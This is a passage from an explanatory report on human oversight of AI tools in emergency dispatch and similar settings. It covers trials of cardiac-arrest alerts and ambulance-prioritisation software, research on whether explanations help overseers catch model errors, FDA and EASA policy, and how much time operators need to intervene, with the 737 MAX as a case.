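None of these differences was statistically significant, and the alerts did not speed up recognition. The software passed its threshold about 20 seconds before the average call-taker recognised the arrest. Call-takers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those who did not see one recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared.

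If the call-takers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent the full response, an ambulance and a physician's vehicle, to 1,519 more people who did not need it. That would have raised the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. The increase is small because most of the false alerts were for calls that had received the full response anyway.

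That is about three extra ambulances a day, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. By the reasoning behind the threshold formula, obeying every alert would have been worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending a full response unnecessarily. Many people would accept 28 extra ambulances to save a life, but recognising 54 arrests would save fewer than 54 lives, because Zicari and colleagues put survival after an arrest outside hospital at generally below 10%. The 2.7% covers only ambulances, and a service may run short of physicians' vehicles first.

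The trial did not measure survival. One of the researchers told Zicari and colleagues that doing so would have required several centres or about eight years.

These results come from software that was trained on calls made in 2014 and used only the words spoken. Its developers made it ignore background sound, including the gasping that often follows a cardiac arrest, because passing buses and scraped chairs set off false alarms. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the accuracy figures are now mostly of historical interest, but how call-takers respond to a warning that is usually wrong may have changed less.

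### Why recognition hardly changed

One reason is that the alerts had little room to improve recognition. The trial included only calls that the software had flagged, and call-takers recognised 90.5% of arrests on those calls without help, compared with 77.5% across all arrests. The alerts could therefore have added at most 9.5 percentage points, less than the ten-point difference that Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect.

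The counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. This does not show that the alerts were useless, because a gain of seven points would be most of the possible improvement.

The high baseline cannot explain why call-takers failed to recognise 22 arrests with a correct alert on the screen. False alarms are the obvious possible cause, since 82% of the displayed alerts were false. Zicari and colleagues raise the possibility of alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because they see so many. But the centre had about 65 call-takers, so each saw only roughly 40 alerts in 16 months, or two or three a month. If false alarms caused the missed arrests, they probably did so by making call-takers trust the alerts less rather than by wearing them out.

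The alerts' record was even worse than 18% when call-takers disagreed with them, which is when an alert matters most. If a lesser response is taken as a sign of disagreement, the disputed alerts comprised 54 unrecognised arrests and 1,519 false alerts, so only about 3% were correct. The habit of ignoring alerts was therefore understandable, but it could have been fatal for a few patients.

There was also little to correct the habit. Zicari and colleagues found no structured way for ambulance crews to tell call-takers what they had found on arrival, so a call-taker who dismissed a correct alert might never learn of the mistake.

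The alerts also included no explanation. An alert that listed "unconscious" and "blue lips" might have persuaded some call-takers, though it would often have repeated what they had just heard.

Training was brief, and Blomberg and colleagues wrote that in hindsight they should have provided more. The lead researcher presented the software in an hour-long session at each of four staff meetings, and a month of practice followed. Accounts differ on what staff were taught to do after an alert. According to the trial report, a call-taker who accepted an alert was to send the full response immediately, but according to Zicari and colleagues, call-takers were to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. If they did that, they were questioning the same person whose answers had misled them, and a caller who had mistaken gasps for breathing would probably give the same answer again.

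Zicari and colleagues also raise the possibility that the call-takers, who had helped design the alert, preferred one that was easy to ignore. A sound might have been harder to overlook than a display.

The trial cannot separate these explanations because it varied only whether the alert appeared. Call-takers had the same training and alert threshold in both groups and never saw the model's reasons. The same people handled calls in both groups, so anything they learned from the displayed alerts could have improved their work on calls without them and hidden part of the benefit. To find out which cause mattered, researchers would have to vary them separately, for instance by showing the words behind half of the alerts and raising the threshold for some call-takers. The alert group had only 22 unrecognised arrests, so such a trial would need far more calls than Copenhagen receives in 16 months.

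Copenhagen put the software into routine use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's results appeared.

### What researchers have tried since

Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in emergency medical call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. They found 18, two of which were randomised trials, including the Copenhagen trial. Another review, *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, also found that researchers rarely tested dispatch tools prospectively.

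Much of the remaining evidence resembles what Copenhagen had in 2019. One retrospective study in the review found that a cardiac-arrest detector already in service had a sensitivity of 86% and a median time to recognition of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. According to AAP's *ESOC 2023*, a Copenhagen stroke model outperformed call handlers on recordings from 2021, with a sensitivity of 63.0% against 52.7% and a positive predictive value of 24.9% against 17.1%. Because both measures were higher, a looser threshold cannot explain the model's advantage. It is more promising than the cardiac-arrest classifier was at the same stage, but tests on recordings cannot show whether call handlers will act on its warnings.

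The review also covers two studies that tested large language models on simulated cases. In one, GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous.

The other randomised trial had a more encouraging result. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied moments at two Swedish dispatch centres, from 2021 to 2024, when two or more low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button, and in a randomly chosen half of the cases the software marked the patient it rated most at risk.

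The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs later turned out to be worst, with ties counting as correct. Dispatchers with the software were correct in 68.3% of 660 situations, and those without it in 62.5% of 585. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

Unlike the call-takers in Copenhagen, these dispatchers mostly followed the advice. They sent the ambulance to the software's choice 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% when they could not see it. Dispatch staff evidently don't reject software advice automatically. The Swedish tool gave advice only when a dispatcher asked for it, at the moment of decision, and an ambulance was going to one of the patients in any case, so the tool could not cause an unnecessary dispatch. These differences from the Copenhagen system may matter more than the quality of the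 model, although a comparison between two trials in different countries can't prove it.

The Swedish result is also fragile. Its P value was .047, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the finding is statistically significant. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias. Dispatchers could see which group they were in, and some may have repeated the request when the software gave them no advice.

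Services are adopting these tools faster than researchers are testing them. In *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*, Constantin (2026) reported that Seattle's fire department introduced its software without public disclosure or a review under the city's surveillance ordinance. The professionals in Carey's survey were more cautious and wanted AI to begin with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

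### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Besides warning that a patient may be in cardiac arrest, software can warn that its own output may be unreliable and pass the case to a person. The handover Gaube and colleagues describe, in which people take over at the limit of a system's competence, depends on such a signal unless the overseer can recognize that limit themselves.

Engineers can produce that signal in several ways. The simplest is to refer cases whose probability falls in a middle band, say between 5% and 30%. Another is to train several models on the same task and refer the cases on which they disagree. A third is to compare each new input with the training data and refer those that are unlike it. A flood-forecasting service might publish its confident forecasts automatically but send a hydrologist any forecast based on heavier rainfall than any in the model's training data.

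The person then needs a fallback procedure, and Lee and colleagues recommend that services establish one for low-confidence predictions, incomplete audio, system interruptions and disagreements with the model. Services also need enough people to review the cases. Many unfamiliar cases arrive at once in a disaster, and a hydrologist who can review five forecasts an hour cannot keep up when the software refers fifty.

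The Swedish trial tested a mild version of this idea. The software's mark was red when its confidence was high and orange when it was low. The colours were informative, since the software's choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence cases. But they made little difference to the dispatchers, who followed the advice 81.7% of the time when the mark was red and 80.3% when it was orange.

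Spangler and colleagues also calculated that 71.8% of decisions would have been correct if the software had decided the high-confidence cases and the dispatchers the rest, compared with 72.2% if the software had decided every case. Referral helps only when people do better than the software on the referred cases, and here the dispatchers apparently did not, perhaps because those cases were hard for them too.

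Referral also produces false alarms. Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and 300 of them are among the 2,000 cases where its confidence is lowest. If the system refers those 2,000 cases to a reviewer, only 15% will contain an error. That is close to the rate for the Copenhagen alerts, and reviewers may come to neglect referrals in the same way. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the other 200 errors uncorrected, because the model's confidence was too high for those cases to be referred.

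Those confident errors are the main weakness of the method. Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues audited the Copenhagen software's mistakes in *When the machine is wrong* (2023). In 31% of the arrests it missed, the caller had described something completely different from a cardiac arrest, and in 28% the patient was reportedly breathing normally. A model will probably give such a call a very low probability, far below a middle band, and several models trained on similar calls may all agree. A detector for unusual inputs has little to flag, because the words are familiar.

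Language barriers appeared in 23% of the missed arrests. When a caller spoke English, the software interpreted the sounds as Danish and passed a transcript of Danish words to its classifier. Identifying the language from the audio would have had a better chance of catching the problem than checking the transcript, where the vocabulary might have looked normal. A button that let the call-taker mark the software as unreliable for that call would not depend on the model's confidence.

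According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), Seattle was warned in a 2019 memo that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, but its fire department began using its AI software in 2023 without addressing this risk. Experts have called for the department to suspend the software until a public evaluation is complete. To detect confident errors of this kind, the evaluators would have to measure sensitivity separately for each group of callers and include the calls on which no prompt appeared.

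## Whether explanations help overseers catch errors

In many experiments, explanations have made people more willing to accept a model's output without making them better at noticing when it was wrong. Developers can attach an explanation to almost any model's output, and some researchers think explanations would have helped Copenhagen's call-takers, who saw alerts without them.

Suppose a model labels every building in a city "standing" or "collapsed" after an earthquake, using aerial photographs from before and after, the measured shaking and each building's age. A coordinator uses the labels to decide where to send rescue teams. The two lowest floors of a six-storey apartment block have given way, but the roof has come down in one piece and looks normal from above. The model labels the block "standing" with 91% confidence. A useful explanation would lead the coordinator to reject that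 label.

### What each method shows

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output one way or the other. The coordinator might see that the block's recent construction and the moderate shaking both counted towards "standing". If the model is a simple weighted sum, these numbers are exact, because each input contributes its weight times its value. For a neural network, developers usually have to estimate them. LIME, a common method, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results. If f is the original model, g the simple one, z an altered copy and w(z) a weight that is larger for copies closer to the real case, LIME looks for a short g that keeps this total small:

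Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The coordinator sees the weights in the approximation g, which describe the original model f only as well as g fits it. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) warns that such an approximation may not use the same features as the original. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a study that applied LIME to three networks for grading dementia from brain scans. All three had an accuracy above 82%, but LIME highlighted partly different brain areas for each. The highlighting doesn't show whether the networks relied on different areas or the approximations were poor.

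Heat maps colour the parts of a photograph that most affected the model's output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. This measures where the model was sensitive to tiny changes in that one photograph, but not why. For the apartment block, the map would probably highlight the roof, and the coordinator would still need to know that a roof can survive a collapse.

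A tool can also display similar past cases, such as buildings from earlier earthquakes with a note of what crews found there. Some models classify a new case by looking up its nearest neighbours, so the displayed cases are the ones that determined the label. When developers add such a lookup to a neural network, it shows which photographs the network represents in similar ways, but not how the network uses those representations to choose a label. If the network labels a damaged building with an intact roof as undamaged, three photographs of undamaged buildings with intact roofs would make the wrong label look well supported.

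A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. For example, the label would have been "collapsed" if there had been debris along the east wall. Anyone can confirm this by running the model on the changed input. A counterfactual accurately describes the model's behaviour but not the steps of its computation, and many other changes might have had the same effect. Amann and colleagues add that useful counterfactuals can be difficult to find and can require a lot of computation.

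A language model can write reasons for a building's label, such as "The roofline is unbroken and the street is clear." It generates this text word by word, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons match whatever produced the label. If one model labels the building and another writes the reasons, the reasons are only a plausible justification. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that text may influence the answer but can still omit something that affected it.

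### Counting the errors that overseers reject

An explanation helps oversight if people reject wrong outputs more often without also rejecting more of the right ones. Overall accuracy can hide a failure on this test. Suppose the model labels 1,000 buildings and gets 100 wrong:

| | Wrong labels rejected, of 100 | Right labels rejected, of 900 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 | 100 |
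| Coordinator without explanations | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| Coordinator with explanations | 20 | 27 | 107 |

Here explanations raise the coordinator's accuracy from 85% to 89%, but only because the coordinator agrees with the model more often. The coordinator catches half as many of the model's errors as before, and the model would have been more accurate alone.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tabulated eight earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people who saw the AI's advice and explanations were right 74.6% of the time, and the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

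A test of oversight also has to include wrong outputs. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study, emergency physicians looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with help from an AI that was right about every image. After its alerts, they ordered a CT scan for about two-thirds of the subtle cases they had initially missed. That is a substantial benefit, but the study can't show how physicians would respond to mistaken advice, a limitation noted in the paper. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* is better suited to that question because its researchers gave physicians both safe and unsafe AI recommendations for six simulated sepsis patients. In an earlier pilot, doctors agreed with the safety ratings 93% of the time.

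Questionnaires are a poor substitute for testing whether overseers catch errors. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses in Shanghai who had used an AI triage tool for at least three months. Nurses who found the tool's reasons easier to understand tended to view it more favourably, and those with a favourable view were more likely to intend to keep using it. The survey didn't measure whether nurses caught the tool's mistakes, so those who liked the explanations might have caught more of them or fewer.

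### What the experiments found

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that each could correct the other. Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted passages in the reviews or short written arguments for the logic questions.

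On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. Using passages chosen by a human expert as explanations did not significantly outperform using those chosen by software.

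The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided and learned to rely on the AI less. Participants had an unusually good chance to learn because they found out after every review whether they had been right, which call-takers rarely do.

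The earthquake coordinator might do better with evidence for both labels. In a pilot for the same experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the software highlighted words supporting each label than when it highlighted only words supporting the AI's choice. But highlighting both also reduced some of the benefit when the AI was right, and in the main experiment overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions.

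Professionals seem to have similar difficulties. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study, published in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, that asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The researchers deliberately biased some of an AI model's predictions and gave about half of the clinicians image-based explanations.

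| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful effect remains possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave over a third of that loss.

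These explanations gave obvious clues that something was wrong. Some highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to why someone can't breathe. The problem resembles that of the image classifier that relied on snow in the background, except that here the people who could see the clues mostly failed to use them. A developer looking for a pattern across hundreds of heat maps is more likely to notice such a problem than a clinician diagnosing one patient.

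More recent studies give little evidence that explanations help people catch errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but the further rise to 88.5% with the heat map was not statistically significant. Because the order was fixed, seeing each scan again may also have contributed to the gains. Another study randomly assigned 118 non-experts to different kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals scored higher than LIME and a similar method on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these measures do not show whether people caught more errors.

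Bansal's participants and Jabbour's clinicians also did not have a caller waiting on the line. An explanation would therefore probably be less useful in a dispatch room than in their studies, because people there have less time to read it and more reason to accept the first answer.

### When a person can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that these results occur because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and most explanations instead describe how the model reached it.

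An AI might predict whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the prediction, ignore it, or solve the maze themselves. If the AI highlights a path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, solutions to some problems in computer science may take exponentially long to find but are quick to check. A person who is more accurate than the AI can use such explanations to outperform it, because they spend time only on the mazes where its path fails.

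Fok tabulated 29 tests of explanations. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and the person and AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification. The team failed to outperform both the person and the AI in 21 of these. It outperformed both in the other three, but apparently by no more than it would have if the person had seen only the AI's answer and confidence.

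The studies' results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, so knowing the results could have influenced their sorting. One of the five successes, a quiz experiment, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as a failure because the AI was better than top players and the experimenters did not report its exact score on the questions used. The theory still explains the bone-density result well, since a heat map over a patient's bones gives no direct evidence about whether the patient has pneumonia.

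According to the theory, an explanation helps the earthquake coordinator only if reading and checking it takes less time than assessing the building from scratch. Suppose a proper inspection of the photographs takes a minute per building, or five hours for 300 buildings. A heat map that takes five seconds to read but doesn't shorten the inspection would add 25 minutes. If the tool instead showed the block's shadows from before and after the earthquake side by side, the coordinator could see in ten seconds that the new one was a third shorter, which would mean the block had lost a third of its height, provided the sun was at the same height in both photographs. Checking all 300 buildings this way would take 50 minutes.

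Fok concludes that faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, is largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. The shadows are useful evidence even if the model never used them, and a perfectly faithful heat map of the roof is little help. The same applies to a language model's written reasons. "The shadow is a third shorter" is worth displaying if the coordinator can check it at once, but "the structure appears stable" offers nothing to check. Faithfulness matters much more to an engineer who wants to know whether the model relies on roofs.

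Explanations make some emergency decisions easier to check than others. When a wildfire camera raises an alert, a box around the suspected smoke lets a lookout check it at a glance. A duty officer can't check a forecast of tomorrow's flood depth in advance, but an explanation that names the gauge behind the forecast at least tells the officer whom to phone. A prompt to transfer a caller to a nurse line is harder to check. The call-taker can confirm that the caller mentioned mild back pain, but the decision depends on whether the patient will get worse, which the call-taker can't determine from the transcript.

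One answer also tends to be easier to verify than its opposite. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a faulty path doesn't prove that there is none. Visible rubble in an overhead photograph can confirm that a building has collapsed, but such a photograph rarely proves that a building is sound. The problem is worse for alerts, because a classifier that misses a cardiac arrest displays nothing, so there is no output to explain.

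### The debate over the cardiac arrest model

Amann and colleagues applied these questions to the Copenhagen software. In four workshops that included two of the people behind the tool, they compared a future in which it stayed opaque with one in which its outputs came with explanations. They weighed arguments and did not test an explanation on call-takers.

Amann and colleagues suggest that the software could highlight the words that most influenced an alert. A call-taker might then notice that a phrase they had dismissed early in the call had become important, or that the alert depended on something irrelevant. Without an explanation, they argue, a call-taker who disagrees with an alert can only comply or refuse, so the software steers the decision more than it supports it. They also point to a circular problem with validation. An opaque tool needs a successful trial to earn its users'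 trust, but the trial may fail because the users don't trust it yet.

However, they note that explanations can also mislead users, who may mistake a correlation for a cause or be distracted from looking for errors by the extra information. The software's owner also keeps the model private, which limits the methods available for explaining it. Above all, call-takers would have to understand each explanation very quickly. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* describes the same conflict between the speed an emergency demands and the detail a full explanation needs, in its discussion of software that detects emotion in callers' voices.

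Amann and colleagues conclude that there would be no valid reason to omit an explanation that is sound, well tested and easy for call-takers to understand. They oppose laws that would require explanations for every tool or ban opaque tools outright, and they say that explanations must not replace clinical trials.

The claim that the call-taker can only comply or refuse is too strong. The call-taker can ask whether the patient's chest is rising, and the answer is better evidence than any highlighted word. An explanation would be most useful if it helped the call-taker choose such a question faster. For example, "Alert based on: snoring" might prompt a call-taker to ask about gasping.

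Highlighting would expose some errors better than others. If speech recognition had misheard a word, the call-taker would see a phrase that nobody had said and could dismiss the alert immediately. But callers can describe a faint and a cardiac arrest in the same words, so "unconscious" and "pale" would look equally convincing in either case. Most of Copenhagen's alerts were false. If seeing the reasons made call-takers trust alerts more, the service would send more unnecessary ambulances along with any extra necessary ones, so a trial would have to count both.

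### How American and aviation regulators treat explanation

The US Food and Drug Administration comes close to adopting the verification argument as policy. Under US law, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions for exemption is that the professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

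FDA explained what this review requires in its January 2026 guidance. The developer should state the software's purpose and inputs, and describe in plain language how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. Professionals should be able to see which kinds of patients the studies left out or where performance varied. The output should also flag missing or corrupted information about the current patient. FDA thinks showing how the software's logic applied to that patient helps, but it accepts machine learning as one of the methods a developer might describe. "Basis" therefore covers much more than an account of the model's computation.

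The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review and urgency increases automation bias. For example, software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk may not be regulated as a device, but similar software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours remains one. By this reasoning, a cardiac-arrest alert would also remain a device, however good its explanation.

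This lets FDA require evidence about the software itself instead of relying on the user to catch its errors, which is sensible when the user has only seconds. It does not ban such tools. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA previously treated urgency under a different condition, and that moving it has not changed the overall approach. FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", so the developer of a tool that diverts minor calls to a nurse could argue that these patients can wait, although the tool's most dangerous error would be diverting a patient who can't.

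In its concept paper on AI, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, puts "operational explainability" under human factors and the explainability needed during development and after operations under AI assurance. Electronics Era's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Safety Critical Systems*, a trade article, describes this as a split between the end user's perspective and the developer's.

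This distinction explains much of the disagreement about whether explanations work. The coordinator needs evidence about one apartment block quickly, while the engineers have weeks to find out whether the model relies on roofs in general. A thousand heat maps might reveal that reliance and prompt the engineers to add photographs taken from the side, even if no single map would have helped the coordinator. Experiments such as Jabbour's show that heat maps give the person making the decision little protection against the model's errors, but not that engineers should stop using the maps.

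In 2026 EASA also proposed a new edition of the paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). If nobody is present to read an explanation, only explanations meant for developers and investigators can still help.

### Alternatives to explaining each output

Rudin would replace opaque models with interpretable ones, which removes the doubt about whether an explanation is faithful but may not help people catch errors. Fok cites two studies in which people did not make significantly better decisions with interpretable models than with explained opaque ones. Amann and colleagues cite evidence that people using a transparent model can be worse at noticing its mistakes, possibly because they have too much information to process. They also warn that a readable type of model stops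 being readable once it has too many inputs or rules. A short list of inputs would still let the coordinator see whether the model's inputs already included the information in a report of a sunken ground floor.

Showing the AI's confidence is simpler than explaining its decisions, and it worked as well in experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of 50 reviews were among the 25 with the lowest confidence, but the researchers first had to recalibrate the AI's unreliable confidence scores. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found a similar pattern in chest X-rays of a severe lung condition. Physicians were more accurate than the model where its confidence was low, and the model was often more accurate where physicians were unsure. Having the model read the X-rays first and pass the uncertain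 ones to clinicians worked better than using either alone.

That result depended on physicians being better at the cases that were difficult for the model, but dispatchers in the Swedish ambulance trial apparently were not. Showing the model's confidence would also not help overseers catch the error on the apartment block, where the model is wrong but 91% confident.

Published failure conditions could help overseers catch errors when the software raises no alert, which explanations attached to alerts cannot do. If the developers tell the coordinator that the model misses collapses in which the roof stays whole, the coordinator can ask for street-level photographs of every block that might have collapsed this way, including those labelled "standing" with high confidence.

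Overseers seem to want information about an AI's strengths and weaknesses. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they used what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded marks. Because these were design workshops, they showed what participants preferred, but not whether this approach helped participants find more errors.

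Failure conditions have to be few enough to remember and easy to recognise in a live case. A coordinator can act on "check blocks with open parking on the ground floor" but not on "less accurate on unusual buildings". Developers can publish only the failures they know about, so the list has to grow as crews report what they found in the buildings.

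## How much time an overseer needs to intervene

An overseer who discovers that a model is wrong still has to correct the error before it hurts someone. The time margin is the time before harm becomes unavoidable, minus the time a person needs to notice, decide and act. If the margin is negative, even an attentive, well-trained overseer will be too late.

### The time margin

Suppose a model controls the gates of a dam and wrongly starts releasing water towards a campsite. The gate has to be shut again within 150 seconds to keep the campsite dry. The operator's response has five parts, and the times below are illustrative:

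| Part | What happens | Readable controller | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator sees the gate moving | 20 s | 20 s |
| Diagnosing | The operator works out whether the release is a mistake | 30 s | 70 s |
| Deciding | The operator chooses to close the gate | 10 s | 20 s |
| Acting | The operator enters the command | 10 s | 10 s |
| Taking effect | The gate closes | 40 s | 40 s |
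| **Total** | | **110 s** | **160 s** |
| **Time margin** | | **+40 s** | **−10 s** |

When a model opens a reservoir gate, its opacity usually adds the most time to diagnosis, because the operator can't see which reading led to the release and has to look for the cause elsewhere. Deciding whether to close the gate can also take longer, because the model may have opened it for a good reason, and closing it could then let the reservoir overflow. Opacity doesn't affect how long the motor takes to move the gate.

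The operator in this example can see the gate move. Noticing a problem takes much longer when the model fails to detect it, as when it misses a cardiac arrest and shows the call-taker nothing. Engineers should therefore start timing when evidence of the problem first becomes available, even if no alarm has sounded. They should also count the gate's closing time only once. A deadline defined as the last moment at which a command would still work already accounts for those 40 seconds.

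People's response times vary, so a positive margin for the average person doesn't protect everyone. Response times often have a long tail, which engineers can represent with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Take a median of 30 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, again as an illustration. The share of responses that take longer than t seconds is

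1 − Φ(ln(t / 30) / 0.6)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. About 12% of responses miss a 60-second deadline and 1% miss a 120-second one. The average response takes only 36 seconds, so a manager who compared the average with the deadline would see no problem.

| Median response | Miss a 60-second deadline | Miss a 120-second deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12% | 1% |
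| 45 seconds | 32% | 5% |
| 60 seconds | 50% | 12% |

If the typical person took 15 seconds longer to diagnose the problem, the share of late responses at the shorter deadline would rise from 12% to 32%. Reading one explanation might add that much time.

Safety engineers often assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten. On the same curve, with a median of 30 seconds, one response in ten would take longer than 65 seconds and one in a hundred longer than 121 seconds. These figures count only late responses, so the company would need a longer deadline or faster staff to allow for wrong ones too.

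A real centre would have to measure its own response times, preferably on busy shifts. It would also have to count the staff who never noticed the problem, because a log of only completed interventions makes staff look faster than they are.

### Times that regulators use

Aviation has one of the shortest figures. According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on approving flight guidance systems, which include autopilots, indicates that pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. A runaway stabiliser is a horizontal tail surface that keeps moving without the pilots' command. Some accounts of the 737 MAX, including the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), give three seconds instead. The Indian news site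 ThePrint splits the four seconds into one to recognise the failure and three to react, which probably explains the difference.

The evidence for such assumptions was weak. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design and called for better ways to validate assumed human responses. The NTSB thought more rigorous methods probably existed by 2019, but certification still did not require manufacturers to use them.

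UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself and the driver need not watch the road. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, though it can begin earlier after a severe failure. The car must also brake or steer by itself if a collision is imminent, so the regulation does not rely on the driver in an emergency. The ten-second minimum does not guarantee that every driver will be ready by then.

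Nuclear regulators work with longer times. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. This is a cautious design rule, not a measurement of how fast operators work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets a plant claim credit for some faster manual actions if it shows, with evidence that includes simulator trials with operating crews, that the time available exceeds the time required by an adequate margin. The American nuclear approach is the best of these models for a dispatch centre because it requires the organisation to time its own people doing the actual task.

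The consequences of a late response also differ. A car under Regulation 157 stops itself if the driver does nothing, and automatic systems protect a British reactor while its operators are still diagnosing the fault. But if pilots take longer than the assumed four seconds, the aircraft may have no other protection.

### The pilots of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS was conventional software, not machine learning. Faulty sensor readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

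The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, although engineers could read its code. Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, found no information about MCAS in the flight crew manuals or training. Not being told about the system affected the pilots in much the same way as an unreadable model would have.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the other warnings the fault would produce and had much less to diagnose. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once.

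In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found the event recorded in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or its customers. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing eventually determined that pilots could react in four seconds or less, which helped it classify the failure as "major" rather than more severe.

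That category affects how much protection the equipment must provide. An optimistic estimate of pilots' response time therefore obscures the chance that they will respond late and weakens the case for a design that could cope if they did.

The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. According to ThePrint, they took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise it and halt MCAS. That is 55 times the assumed four seconds. They survived because they could counter each activation with switches on the control wheel while they worked out what was wrong, so the time they had depended partly on how well they kept doing this.

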